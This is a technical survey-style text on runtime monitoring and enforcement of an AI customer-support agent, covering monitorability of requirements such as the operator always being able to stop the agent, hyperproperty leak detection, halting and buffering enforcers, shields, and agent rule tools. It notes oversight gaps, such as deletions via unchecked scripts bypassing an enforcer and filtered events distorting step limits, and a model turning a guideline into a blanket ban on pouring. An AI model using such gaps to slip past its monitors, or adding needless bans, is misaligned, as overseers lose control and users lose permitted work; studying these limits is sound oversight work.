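Observational determinism avoids mixed quantifiers, but its monitor can report a leak only if it receives two runs with the same public inputs. Chalupa and colleagues tested how often this happens with a simulated robot on a 10 × 10 grid. The robot had a secret target and a public list of areas to pass through, and the monitor checked whether the robot's visible path revealed the target. Using observed runs alone, the monitor often needed hundreds of runs to find a violation, and it stopped after 2,048. When the list had more than nine areas, it never found one. With a generator that sampled further runs with the same public input, it typically needed only one or two observed runs.

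The same problem affects R6. Suppose each of Ben's messages is one of 20 equally likely questions and sessions are independent. The first repeated session then comes after about 2,200 sessions on average with five messages per session, and after about 4 million with ten. Real customers write free text, which repeats even less often. Only the inputs up to the differing reply have to match, so leaks early in a session are easier to catch. Even then, the secrets in the two sessions must differ in a way that affects the reply.

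For R6, the monitor must also store one old session for each distinct sequence of public inputs, because a later session may repeat any of them. If all sessions had to produce identical replies regardless of input, storing the first session would be enough. Finkbeiner and colleagues' tool, RVHyper, saves memory by storing the beginnings that runs share only once and by discarding a run if another stored run imposes at least the same constraints on future runs.

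The operator can create a match instead of waiting for one. In secure multi-execution, a second copy of the program receives the same public inputs with default values in place of the secrets, and a monitor compares the outputs. For the support agent, the operator would replay Ben's messages with a dummy version of Ann's file, on a copy of the server so that the replay can't delete real files. If the agent makes random choices, both copies must make the same ones, or the replies may differ by chance.

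## Requirements about what the system could do

R7 requires that the operator be able to stop the agent at every point, whether or not anyone ever does. A run in which nobody presses stop could come from an agent whose stop control works or from one whose control is disconnected, but only the first agent meets R7.

Comparing runs, as HyperLTL does, is not enough either. Two agents can have exactly the same runs and still differ in when the operator can stop them:

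- After a ticket, agent A can answer, and the operator can also stop it.
- On receiving a ticket, agent B moves at random into one of two states. In one state it can only answer, and in the other the operator can only stop it.

Both agents produce either *ticket, answer* or *ticket, stop*. After a ticket, however, the operator can always stop A but only sometimes stop B.

Requirements like R7 are branching-time properties, which concern the choices open to a system in each of its states. R1 to R3, as we have treated them so far, are linear-time properties because they concern one run at a time.

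### A logic for abilities

A labelled transition system describes a system by its states and the events that lead from one state to another. Here is a small agent that loses its stop control when it deletes a file:

| State | Possible events |
|---|---|
| idle | *ticket* leads to busy, *stop* leads to stopped |
| busy | *answer* leads to idle, *delete* leads to locked, *stop* leads to stopped |
| locked | *backup* leads back to locked |
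| stopped | none |

Hennessy–Milner logic with recursion describes the states of such systems. Besides "and" and "or", it has two operators for events:

- $[a]\varphi$ means that after every possible $a$, the system is in a state that satisfies $\varphi$. If $a$ is impossible, this is trivially true, so $[a]\,false$ means that $a$ is impossible.
- $\langle a\rangle\varphi$ means that some $a$ is possible that leads to a state satisfying $\varphi$. So $\langle a\rangle\,true$ means that $a$ is possible.

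The requirement that separates agents A and B is $[ticket]\langle stop\rangle\,true$. It covers only the moment after the first ticket, so for R7 the formula has to repeat. Let $work$ stand for any event except *stop*. Then R7 is

$$\max X.\,\big(\langle stop\rangle\,true \;\wedge\; [work]X\big)$$

The variable $X$ stands for the formula itself, so the formula requires that the operator can stop the agent now and that the same holds after any other event. Formally, $X$ is a set of states, and $\max$ selects the largest set that fits this description, called the greatest fixed point.

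For a finite system, we can find this set by starting with all states and repeatedly removing those that do not belong. In the example, *stop* is impossible in "locked" and "stopped", so we remove both. Then we remove "busy", because a deletion leads from it to "locked", and finally "idle", because a ticket leads from it to "busy". No state is left, so the agent violates R7 from the start. If the agent has no permission to delete files, "idle" and "busy" remain, so the agent meets R7.

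The operator $\min$ selects the smallest set instead, the least fixed point, which we find by starting with no states and adding those that fit. With $\min$ in place of $\max$, even the agent that cannot delete would fail. "Idle" could enter the set only after "busy", and "busy" only after "idle". The formula would then also require that the agent cannot work forever. But $\min$ is the right choice for the opposite of R7:

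$$\min X.\,\big([stop]\,false \;\vee\; \langle work\rangle X\big)$$

This means that finitely many events can take the agent to a state where the operator cannot stop it.

### Monitors that follow one run

Francalanza, Aceto and Ingolfsdottir (2017), in *Monitorability for the Hennessy-Milner Logic with Recursion*, determined which formulas of this logic a monitor can check. Their monitors are small processes that can reach the verdicts *yes*, *no* and *end*, where *end* means that the monitor has stopped without reaching a decision. The monitor $a.m$ waits for the event $a$ and continues as $m$, while $m + n$ can continue as either $m$ or $n$. The monitor $rec\,x.m$ runs $m$ and starts again whenever it reaches $x$.

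The monitor follows the system and never blocks it. If the monitor has no transition for an event, its verdict permanently becomes *end*. For example, the monitor *ticket.answer.yes* should accept only if the first two events are a ticket and an answer. On the run *ticket, backup, answer*, its verdict becomes *end* at the backup. If it skipped the backup instead, it would wrongly accept at the answer.

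R1 becomes a requirement on the agent if we read it as "the agent is unable to delete a file before an approval". With $rest$ for every event except deletions and approvals, the formula and its monitor are

$$\max X.\,\big([delete]\,false \;\wedge\; [rest]X\big) \qquad\qquad rec\,x.\,(delete.no + rest.x)$$

After an approval, this monitor's verdict is *end*, whereas the verdict of the monitor for single runs was "satisfied". The approval settles R1 for the current run, but it does not show that the agent meets R1, because the same agent might delete a file before an approval in another run.

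### Correct verdicts about a system

Soundness and completeness now apply to systems instead of runs. A monitor rejects a system if at least one of the system's runs leads to the verdict *no*, and accepts it if at least one leads to *yes*. The monitor is sound if every system it rejects violates the requirement and every system it accepts meets the requirement. It is violation-complete if it rejects every system that violates the requirement.

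This gives an operator a weaker guarantee than the corresponding one for single runs. A violation-complete monitor for R1 can detect any agent that is able to delete a file without approval, but only on a run where the agent does so. If the agent never does, it still violates R1, but the monitor doesn't report the violation.

A useful monitor of this kind can have only one of the two conclusive verdicts. If a monitor outputs *yes* after a prefix $t$ and *no* after a prefix $u$, then it both accepts and rejects some system that can produce both prefixes, and one of those verdicts must be wrong. Therefore, only requirements that every system meets or that no system meets can have a monitor that is complete for both verdicts. Francalanza and colleagues call a formula monitorable if it has a sound monitor that is complete for violations or for satisfactions.

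### The two monitorable fragments

They prove that two small grammars cover everything monitorable in this sense. The first, sHML, gives the formulas whose violations a monitor can report, and the second, cHML, those whose satisfactions it can report:

$$\theta \;::=\; true \;\mid\; false \;\mid\; [a]\theta \;\mid\; \theta \wedge \theta \;\mid\; \max X.\theta \;\mid\; X$$

$$\pi \;::=\; true \;\mid\; false \;\mid\; \langle a\rangle\pi \;\mid\; \pi \vee \pi \;\mid\; \min X.\pi \;\mid\; X$$

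A program can build the monitor by translating the formula piece by piece:

| sHML | cHML | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| $false$ | $true$ | *no* for sHML, *yes* for cHML |
| $[a]\theta$ | $\langle a\rangle\pi$ | $a.m$, where $m$ is the monitor for the rest |
| $\theta_1 \wedge \theta_2$ | $\pi_1 \vee \pi_2$ | $m_1 + m_2$ |
| $\max X.\theta$ | $\min X.\pi$ | $rec\,x.m$ |
| $X$ | $X$ | $x$ |

The translation also has to remove parts that cannot affect the result. For example, $\langle approve\rangle\,true \vee false$ just means that an approval is possible. A literal translation would be $approve.yes + no$, which could reject a system at its first event, even if that event is an approval.

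The resulting monitor may be nondeterministic. For $[delete]\,false \wedge [delete][backup]\,false$, it is $delete.no + delete.backup.no$. It could take the second branch at a deletion and miss the violation. It is still violation-complete, because the definition only requires that it *can* reach *no*. An operator would want a deterministic version, which always exists but can be doubly exponentially longer.

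To prove that nothing else is monitorable, Francalanza and colleagues reverse the translation. They convert any monitor whose only conclusive verdict is *no* into an sHML formula by replacing *no* with $false$, *end* with $true$, $a.m$ with $[a]$, $+$ with $\wedge$ and $rec$ with $\max$. The monitor rejects exactly the systems that violate this formula. If the monitor is also sound and violation-complete for some other formula $\varphi$, it rejects exactly the systems that violate $\varphi$, so the two formulas are equivalent. The same argument applies to *yes* and cHML.

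A formula can therefore lie outside both grammars and still be monitorable, but only if it has the same meaning as a formula in one of them. For example, $\langle approve\rangle\,false \vee [delete]\,false$ is outside both, but its first part is never true, so it is equivalent to $[delete]\,false$.

### Why R7 fails

R7 combines $\max$, $\wedge$ and $[work]$ from sHML with $\langle stop\rangle$ from cHML, so it fits neither grammar. Francalanza and colleagues list as non-monitorable the nearly identical requirement that it is possible to close a server after any number of serviced requests.

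Rewriting R7 as an equivalent formula can't make it monitorable, because a sound monitor can never give a verdict on it. Suppose a monitor rejects an agent after some prefix. We can modify that agent by adding a working stop control to every state that lacks one. The modified agent can produce the same prefix, so the monitor rejects it too, although it meets R7. A sound monitor can't accept after any prefix either, because an agent that becomes unstoppable only after a million more tickets could have produced the same events.

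A log contains only what happened. If someone stops the agent, the log proves that stopping was possible at that point, which is enough to settle two related requirements. It confirms "the operator can stop the agent at some point", and it refutes "nobody can ever stop the agent":

$$\min X.\,\big(\langle stop\rangle\,true \vee \langle work\rangle X\big) \qquad\qquad \max X.\,\big([stop]\,false \wedge [work]X\big)$$

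To report a violation of R7, a monitor would need evidence that stopping was *impossible* in some state, which the absence of a *stop* event does not provide. To confirm R7, it would need information about every state the agent could reach, including those the agent never visited.

### The same logic over single runs

Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019), in *Adventures in Monitorability*, apply the logic to single infinite runs. Each point of a run has exactly one next event, so $\langle a\rangle\varphi$ now means that the next event is $a$ and the rest of the run satisfies $\varphi$. The formula $[a]\varphi$ means that *if* the next event is $a$, the rest satisfies $\varphi$. Many more formulas then become monitorable:

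| A monitor can report | Over single runs | About systems |
|---|---|---|
| Every violation and every satisfaction | any formula without $\min$ or $\max$ | only formulas that are always true or always false |
| Every violation | any formula without $\min$ | formulas without $\min$, $\vee$ or $\langle a\rangle$ |
| Every satisfaction | any formula without $\max$ | formulas without $\max$, $\wedge$ or $[a]$ |

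As before, these fragments cover all monitorable formulas of the logic up to equivalence.

The difference arises because an event can show that a formula is false for a run without showing that it is false for the agent. If the next event in a run is a ticket, then $\langle stop\rangle\,true$ is false for that run but may still be true of the agent. Disjunction is also easier to monitor over single runs, because two submonitors can follow the same run, and the whole monitor rejects once both have rejected.

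If there are finitely many event types, the extra operators add no expressive power to violation monitoring over single runs. "The next event is an answer" can be rewritten as "the next event is not a ticket, not a deletion, and so on", which needs only $[a]$, $false$ and $\wedge$. More generally, Aceto and colleagues prove that every formula without $\min$ is equivalent to an sHML formula over infinite runs. The same grammar therefore describes the violation-monitorable requirements under both readings.

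They also prove that a system meets an sHML formula exactly when each of its runs does, including runs that end. A requirement about what the system could do is therefore violation-monitorable in this logic only if it is equivalent to a safety property that every run must meet, as R1 is. However, the single-run monitor for R1 may report "satisfied" after an approval, which would be unsound as a verdict about the agent.

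R7's formula means something very different when it is read over single runs rather than as a requirement about what the system could do. Over single runs, $\max X.(\langle stop\rangle\,true \wedge [work]X)$ is true only of runs that begin with a stop. A monitor can check this at the first event, but an operator who used it would reject any agent that did some work. An algorithm's verdict that the formula is monitorable over single runs therefore doesn't establish whether the requirement about what the system could do is monitorable.

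### Combining evidence from several runs

Suppose the agent must never have the power both to approve and to delete as its next action:

$$[approve]\,false \;\vee\; [delete]\,false$$

This is trivially true of any single run, since the next event can't be both. As a requirement on the agent, it is a real restriction, but one run cannot show that the agent violates it. If the agent begins by deleting a file, nobody can return to the start to check whether it could have approved something instead.

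A monitor can get the missing evidence from a second run. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb, 2025) describes a monitor that collects prefixes from repeated runs of the same system, each starting from the same initial state. After each new prefix, the monitor uses inference rules to check whether the collection proves a violation. In this example, one run that begins with an approval and another that begins with a deletion are enough to prove it.

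The evidence is harder to combine if the choice comes later:

$$[ticket]\,\big([approve]\,false \;\vee\; [delete]\,false\big)$$

The monitor might record two runs, *ticket, approve* and *ticket, delete*. But the agent could be like agent B, where a ticket leads at random to a state in which the agent can only approve or to one in which it can only delete. Such an agent meets the requirement, so the two runs prove a violation only if *ticket* is deterministic, meaning that from the same state it always leads to equivalent states. In practice, the log must then record two tickets differently if they could leave the agent with different powers.

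Achilleos and colleagues therefore extend sHML with disjunction, on the condition that every event checked before a disjunction is deterministic. They prove that violations of all these formulas are monitorable over several runs and that, up to equivalence, their monitors can handle no other formulas. Both results also assume that any internal steps the monitor records are deterministic. If some are not, the monitor can stop combining runs at that point, which keeps it sound but may make it miss violations.

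The method applies to programs whose components exchange messages. In one example, a server wakes two helpers before it replies, and then one helper can request memory and the other can close the connection. If the log names the helpers, the monitor can combine two runs to prove that both actions were possible in the same state. If the helpers' addresses are private, the log shows only that some internal message passed. The two runs may then have gone through different states, so the monitor cannot combine them.

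### How many runs a formula needs

The shape of a formula gives a lower limit on the number of prefixes. Achilleos and colleagues calculate a number $b$ as follows:

$$b(false) = 0 \qquad b(true) = b(X) = \infty \qquad b([a]\varphi) = b(\max X.\varphi) = b(\varphi)$$

$$b(\varphi \wedge \psi) = \min\{b(\varphi),\, b(\psi)\} \qquad b(\varphi \vee \psi) = b(\varphi) + b(\psi) + 1$$

A monitor needs at least $b(\varphi) + 1$ different prefixes to prove a violation. The value of $b$ for a conjunction is the smaller of its two parts' values, because refuting one part is enough, and for a disjunction it is their sum, because both parts must fail. The rule about approving and deleting has $b = 1$, so the monitor needs at least two prefixes. A rule that forbids the agent to have three particular powers at once has $b = 2$, so the monitor needs at least three. If $b$ is infinite, no system can violate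 the formula.

This bound applies only if the alternatives in each disjunction begin with different events. Otherwise, one run may refute several alternatives. For example, the run *ticket, answer* refutes both alternatives in $[ticket]\,false \vee [ticket][answer]\,false$.

There is no matching upper limit. Consider the rule that if the agent can delete now, it cannot also approve now, and the same rule applies after the next ticket:

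$$\max X.\,\big([delete]\,false \;\vee\; ([approve]\,false \wedge [ticket]X)\big)$$

Here $b = 1$ again, but suppose the agent can always delete and can approve only after $n$ tickets. The monitor then needs to see a deletion after each number of tickets from 0 to $n$, plus an approval after $n$ tickets, which makes $n + 2$ prefixes. The operator may have to wait for many more runs than that, because the monitor cannot steer the agent towards the missing prefixes.

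### Testing R7 again

Observing several runs does not help with R7. The extended grammar adds disjunction, but R7's difficulty is $\langle stop\rangle\,true$, and Achilleos and colleagues prove that violations of "some $a$ is possible" cannot be monitored over any number of runs. Any finite collection of prefixes produced by an unstoppable agent could also have come from the same agent with a working stop control. A finite collection can't confirm R7 either, since the agent might become unstoppable after more events than any recorded run contains.

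The operator therefore needs a different kind of evidence. Achilleos and colleagues cite earlier work by Aceto and others in which the log also records what a system could or could not have done in each state. If a trusted component reports with every event whether the stop control is connected, R7 becomes the safety property $G\,connected$. A monitor can then report every disconnection as it happens. Its verdict depends on what the component reports, so it would miss a control that is connected but does not work.

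Testing gives more direct evidence. Unlike a passive monitor, a tester can steer the system and observe a refusal. The log then needs separate events for pressing the control and for the agent stopping, and the operator can monitor

$$G\big(press \to F_{[0,5]}\,stopped\big)$$

This is a deadline requirement like R4, so a monitor can report every failed attempt. The requirement does not cover points at which nobody pressed the control, so for those the operator has to examine the agent's design, for example by model checking the part that handles *stop*.

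## Preventing violations instead of detecting them

A monitor for R1 reports an unapproved deletion, but by then the file is gone. An enforcement mechanism receives each event before it takes effect and can change what happens next. It may stop the agent, hold an event back, drop it or replace it with another. Falcone and colleagues describe two usual demands on the run that results:

- **Soundness:** the resulting run meets the requirement.
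- **Transparency:** the mechanism changes as little as possible, so a run that already meets the requirement comes out the same.

A mechanism may stop the agent, so runs in this section can be finite. Each requirement therefore needs a rule for which finite runs are acceptable. For R3, a finite run is acceptable if no ticket is open when it ends.

### Halting the system

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies mechanisms that watch a system's steps and terminate it when the next step would break the requirement. It describes them with security automata. One example forbids sending messages after reading a file. Its automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the second has no transition for sending. Before each step, the mechanism checks whether the automaton has a transition for it. If it does, the system takes the step and the automaton moves; otherwise,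 the mechanism terminates the system. The automaton for R1 similarly has no transition for a deletion until someone has approved one.

Such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. If a prefix is unacceptable as it stands, the mechanism must block it even when it could still grow into an acceptable run, because the system might stop there. Blocking the prefix also blocks every run that begins with it. The mechanism must also reject each violating run after finitely many steps. A requirement that fits both conditions is a safety property. In Schneider's example from electronic commerce, a mechanism can stop a paid seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but it cannot guarantee delivery because the seller may do nothing.

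R6 itself cannot be enforced, for a different reason: no single run shows whether a reply depended on a secret. But a mechanism can enforce a stricter rule that implies R6, such as "never open Ann's file while talking to Ben". This rule also blocks harmless uses of the file. In the extreme case, a rule that permits no runs implies every requirement.

Preventing a violation can also take more computation than reporting it. In Kim and colleagues' example of a run that encodes a program, a monitor may report the violation late. An enforcement mechanism has to decide before the event happens, which here would mean deciding whether the program ever halts.

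A mechanism's memory also limits which requirements it can enforce. Philip Fong, whose work Falcone and colleagues summarise, studied mechanisms that record which events have occurred but not their order. Such a mechanism can enforce R1 but not "no deletion if a ticket has arrived since the last approval", because it cannot distinguish *approve, ticket* from *ticket, approve*.

Schneider assumes that the mechanism can stop the system at any point and that the system cannot tamper with it. A mechanism like this satisfies R7 if an operator can trigger it.

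### Holding events back

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker gave enforcement mechanisms more power with edit automata, which can suppress events and insert them later. An edit automaton can therefore hold back part of a run until the run so far is acceptable. This lets it enforce infinite renewal properties, where an infinite run meets the requirement exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are acceptable. The automaton releases the events it holds each time the run reaches an acceptable prefix, so it eventually releases every event of a good run but nothing after the last acceptable prefix of a bad one.

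Falcone and colleagues build such mechanisms from monitors with four verdicts, replacing each verdict with an operation:

| Verdict after the new event | Operation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| satisfied | off | release everything and stop checking |
| currently true | dump | release the held events and the new one |
| currently false | store | hold the new event back |
| violated | halt | stop the system and release nothing more |

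R3 needs only "dump" and "store", because its verdict is never final. Here is the mechanism at work on a short run:

| New event | Ticket open? | Operation | Released now | Still held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *backup* | no | dump | *backup* | nothing |
| *ticket* | yes | store | nothing | *ticket* |
| *backup* | yes | store | nothing | *ticket, backup* |
| *answer* | no | dump | *ticket, backup, answer* | nothing |
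| *ticket* | yes | store | nothing | *ticket* |

If the agent never answers the last ticket, that ticket and everything after it stay in the buffer, which may grow without limit. The output is *backup, ticket, backup, answer*, which meets R3 because no ticket in it is open, so by the definition the mechanism has enforced R3. But the customer who sent the last ticket still has no answer, and no mechanism of this kind can make the agent write a correct one.

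Delay can cause the failure it is meant to prevent. If the agent must search a database before it can answer, and the mechanism holds back the search until the answer arrives, the agent never searches or answers. Holding back the ticket is worse, because the agent cannot answer a ticket it has not received.

Buffering suits a requirement such as "every refund is eventually entered in the accounts". The mechanism holds the refund order until the agent has written the entry, then releases both. This works if the customer can wait and the agent doesn't need the bank's confirmation to write the entry.

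### Enforceable is not the same as monitorable

Falcone and colleagues call a requirement enforceable if every infinite run that breaks it has a longest acceptable prefix, which an enforcement mechanism can output in place of the run. They prove that the enforceable requirements are exactly the response properties, a class that includes all safety, guarantee and obligation properties.

Outside this class, the mechanism can fail to prevent violations. Consider the requirement that deletions eventually stop, $FG\,\neg delete$, where a finite run is acceptable if it does not end with a deletion. Suppose the agent alternates between deleting a file and answering a ticket forever. The mechanism holds back each deletion, but the next answer makes the prefix acceptable again, so the mechanism releases both actions. It therefore ends up allowing every action in a run that violates the requirement.

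Enforceability and classical monitorability therefore divide requirements differently:

| | Passes the classical test | Fails the classical test |
|---|---|---|
| Enforceable | R1 | R3 |
| Not enforceable | $FG\,\neg delete \vee F\,shutdown$ | $FG\,\neg delete$ |

R3 is enforceable because the mechanism needs to check only whether a ticket is currently open. In the lower left cell, an agent that is never shut down can still alternate between deletions and answers. Falcone and colleagues' example for this cell is a server that must, from some point on, always grant a resource. A server that alternates between denials and grants forever breaks this requirement, even though infinitely many prefixes of its run are acceptable.

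Their definition counts requirements such as R2 as enforceable even though the mechanism's output can violate them. The mechanism withholds every action until the agent writes a backup. If the agent never writes one, the output is empty and therefore also lacks a backup. Falcone and colleagues permit this and suggest marking the output as incorrect. Ligatti and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the empty run is always acceptable.

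The negative results, however, depend on transparency. A mechanism that blocks every deletion after the hundredth enforces $FG\,\neg delete$, but it also changes the run of an agent that would have deleted 101 files and then stopped, which already met the requirement. An operator who accepts such changes can enforce more than the table indicates.

### Events that the mechanism cannot block

Schneider noticed that some safety properties cannot be enforced by halting the system. One is the rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds, because time keeps passing after the system halts. If the limit is a number of execution steps instead, an enforcement mechanism can terminate the system before it exceeds the limit.

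Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turned this observation into a general theory. They divide events into controllable ones, which the mechanism can prevent by terminating the system, and events it can only observe, such as clock ticks. Two of their examples have the same time limit:

- After a failed login attempt, nobody may log in for 3 time units. This is enforceable. The mechanism cannot prevent the failure or the passing of time, but it can block a login that comes too early.
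- The system must deliver within 3 time units of a request. This is not enforceable. After 3 units without a delivery the run still complies, and the next clock tick breaks the rule.

R4 is like the second example. Stopping the agent just before the 60 seconds end would not be transparent, because an answer might have come in the last second.

Basin and colleagues prove that a halting mechanism can enforce a requirement exactly when three conditions hold:

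1. Every violation becomes certain at a controllable event.
2. A program can decide, for every prefix, whether it could still belong to a run that complies.
3. The empty run complies.

The same rule can therefore be enforceable in one system but not in another. Another example is a rule that requires a system to respond to a failure by undoing its recent actions in reverse order. A second failure during the undoing breaks the rule. The mechanism can enforce this rule if it can prevent failures, but not if it can only observe them.

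Deciding whether a halting mechanism exists is PSPACE-complete for LTL formulas and for finite automata, whereas the exact complexity of the classical test for LTL is not known. The problem is EXPSPACE-complete with deadlines in whole time units and undecidable for automata with a stack.

For the support agent, people's approvals are only observable and deletions should be controllable, which makes R1 and R5 enforceable. This depends on every deletion passing through the mechanism. If the agent can also delete files by running a script that the mechanism doesn't check, the guarantee no longer holds. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find, and that the definition of "send" has to include them all. Hublet, Basin and colleagues address the same gap between the abstract events in a rule and the low-level actions of a program in *Instrumenting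 Runtime Enforcement*. Developers have to make sure that each action reports the right event.

### Causing events, with deadlines and data

A mechanism that can start actions as well as stop them can enforce some deadlines. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) applies enforcement to European data protection law and records whether the mechanism can observe, cause or suppress each type of event. One of its rules about data use is enforceable if the mechanism can suppress data use.

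If answers are causable, R4 becomes enforceable too. When a ticket has waited 59 seconds, the mechanism sends a standard reply. It has to do this without waiting for the agent to act, and *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this. The enforcer can suppress some of the system's events and cause others in response, and it can also cause events at a clock tick when the system has done nothing. The rules are written in metric first-order temporal logic, the language the tool MonPoly monitors. Hublet and colleagues define a part of this logic that is enforceable in their model and give a sound algorithm for enforcing it.

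Whether the standard reply counts as an answer depends on what the operator meant by R4. The mechanism guarantees R4 if "we have received your message" is enough, but if the reply has to solve the customer's problem, the mechanism only makes the log appear to satisfy R4.

R5 carries a similar risk. The mechanism should suppress any deletion that lacks a valid approval. If approvals were causable, it could satisfy the formula by issuing an approval itself and then letting the deletion through. The operator therefore has to mark approvals as events that the mechanism may only observe.

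*Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025) extends the method to rules with aggregations, which are calculations over many events. For example, an operator could limit each customer's total refunds in any 30 days. The paper's tool, EnfGuard, is the first proactive enforcer to support aggregations. It handled realistic rules without special adaptation in six benchmarks, which included real-world logs.

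Some rules restrict what a system receives as well as what it sends. A mechanism can block the system's outputs, but inputs come from outside the system. Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2023) study enforcement strategies for requirements that cover both in *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties*.

### Shields

A shield corrects a system's choices while the system keeps running. It lets safe actions through and replaces any unsafe action with a safe one.

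To prevent violations, a shield has to look ahead. Suppose the support agent's server must never hold more than three uploaded files. At each step, the agent acts first, and then a customer may upload one file, which nobody can block. If the server holds three files and the agent does anything except move one to the archive, the next upload breaks the rule. The shield therefore replaces the agent's action with "archive one file" whenever the server is full. It never needs to interfere when the server holds two files or fewer.

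No transparent halting mechanism can enforce this rule, because the violation happens at the upload. The shield enforces it by acting one step earlier, so it sometimes overrides an action that would have done no harm, since the customer might not have uploaded anything.

For more complicated requirements, researchers treat shielding as a game in which the shield chooses the system's actions and the environment determines everything else. The shield only has to keep the game in positions from which the shield can still win. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the STARs*, apply this to learned policies that choose actions at random, and to omega-regular requirements, including long-run ones. Their shields can enforce the requirement more aggressively when necessary and otherwise leave the policy room to make the choices it was optimised for. They can also adapt during a run if the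 requirement changes or part of the machine fails.

### When to report, halt, delay or correct

1. **Halt** if the violation becomes certain at an event that the mechanism can block, and stopping is safe. R1 and R5 qualify. It is often enough to refuse the one deletion and let the agent try something else.
2. **Delay** if later events can make the run acceptable, nobody is harmed by the wait, and those later events do not depend on the ones being held. Refunds that wait for an entry in the accounts are an example.
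3. **Correct** if the mechanism has a replacement that is known in advance to be acceptable, such as archiving a file. This also covers cases where the violating event itself cannot be blocked but an earlier action can be changed.
4. **Report** in all other cases, and whenever a wrong intervention would do more damage than the violation.

R3 is in the last group. Stopping the agent leaves the tickets unanswered, delay only hides them, and a standard reply may not help the customer. The operator can instead have a monitor list the open tickets with their waiting times and pass the oldest to a person.

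## What this means for checking AI agents

The table gives the result for each of the support agent's requirements, assuming the log is complete and every event in it is labeled correctly.

| Requirement | Classical test | What a monitor can report | What else the operator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: no deletion without earlier approval | passes | every violation, and satisfaction if an approval comes first | nothing |
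| R2: a backup eventually | passes | every satisfaction, no violation | a deadline, to learn that a backup is missing |
| R3: every ticket eventually answered | fails | nothing | one of the repairs below |
| R4: every ticket answered within 60 seconds | passes | every violation | a clock |
| R5: every deletion approved by someone entitled | passes | every violation | a record of approved files, which can keep growing |
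| R6: replies independent of others' secrets | passes as observational determinism, fails as noninference | a leak, if two sessions with the same public inputs get different replies | replays with dummy secrets |
| R7: the operator can always stop the agent | does not apply, because R7 is not about single runs | nothing, over any number of runs | tests of the stop control |
| R8: long-run average below 20 seconds | fails | no verdict, but an estimate | answer times that follow a stable pattern |

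### Repairs and what they give away

An operator who cannot monitor a requirement as written can add a deadline to it, which turns R3 into R4. An agent that answers after 61 seconds meets R3 but breaks R4, so somebody has to choose a limit and accept alarms about answers that were only late.

A deadline can also count steps. The *SoK* survey of formal methods for fact-checking gives "a drift alarm fires within k steps" as a rule that past-time LTL can express. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, warns that such a limit counts only the events that reach the monitor. If a filter removes diagnostic events, a limit of six observations covers more of the run than the operator intended, and an old approval can look recent.

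Another repair is to make every session end and judge the requirement then. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, build this into a tool called Agent-C. One of its rule forms, "After", can require the agent to close every file it opens, which has the same shape as R3. Before each tool call, a solver checks whether the log plus the proposed call could still be extended into a finished run that obeys all the rules. Agent-C discards the call unless the solver finds that it could. So if one rule requires the agent to close every file it opens and another forbids closing files, Agent-C blocks any call to open a file.

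Agent-C treats an open file as a violation only when the agent tries to finish. If the file is still open then, the session ends with an error, and the proof that runs comply covers only sessions that end without one. Agent-C can therefore detect that the agent failed to close the file, but it cannot make the agent close it. As with AgentLTL's "eventually" rules, the operator learns of a violation only when the session ends.

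The operator can also rely on a stated assumption, such as "the agent answers within five events or never again", which made violations of R3 detectable. But replacing the language model behind the agent could make the assumption false without anyone noticing.

Accepting an estimate means giving up soundness. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) addresses formulas like R3, on which a classical monitor never reaches a verdict. Its monitor chooses a verdict by maximum likelihood, preferring the explanation that makes the observations most probable. *ProbGuard* (2025) uses estimates for household robots and self-driving cars. It learns a Markov chain of the agent's behaviour, calculates the probability that the rest of the run will meet the requirement, and bases its interventions on that probability. The estimate reflects how the agent behaved while the chain was being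 learned, so it may be misleading if the agent has changed.

Finally, the operator can look for evidence other than monitoring. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent's plan before it runs. It builds on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design in which one language model writes the whole plan as a short program and a separate model, with no access to tools, reads any untrusted text. CaMeLoT translates the program into a finite-state machine, and a model checker examines every path through it. This answers questions about the plan that no monitor could answer about a run. One rule requires the agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it creates, which again has the shape of R3. Another rule form, "after $a$, $b$ remains possible", has the shape of R7.

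In one experiment, the researchers wrote a safe plan for an agent that handles security alerts and seven unsafe variants that each broke a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL, which checks each call separately, caught one.

But a correct plan does not guarantee a correct outcome. The rule about human approval is satisfied once the plan calls the function that requests approval, even if the human refuses. The finite-state machine also contains paths that the program can never take, because it allows every loop to run any number of times. For rules about every path, these extra paths can at worst make CaMeLoT block a good plan, but for rules that say something "remains possible", they can hide a violation. For example, a plan that calls the stop function only inside a loop over an empty list will never call it, but the machine still has a path that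 includes the call. I would therefore not accept a pass on a rule of the same form as R7 without checking that the program can take the path that satisfies it.

### Rule systems for language-model agents

Most rule systems for agents avoid the monitorability problem because their rules can only forbid the next action based on what has happened so far. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule a trigger, a check and a response. For example, before a money transfer, a rule checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. The checks are small programs that read the user's request and the run so far, so such a rule expresses a safety property. A rule can also be triggered by the end of the task, when it can check whether "eventually" duties were met.

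Wang and colleagues tested the rules on a code-writing agent with 750 risky instructions. According to their results table, the agent tried to run a program 422 times and the rules flagged 333 of the programs. Most of the other 89 did not contain the intended flaw, and when programs without the flaw are excluded, the rules caught 91%. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless. In tests with a household-robot agent, the rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories, while the share of safe tasks that the agent completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The checks took about 1 to 3 milliseconds.

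Language models can also write the rules. OpenAI's o1 wrote rules that caught 87% of the risky code in new examples, but it turned a vague guideline about pouring liquids into a ban on all pouring, which would stop a robot from watering a plant.

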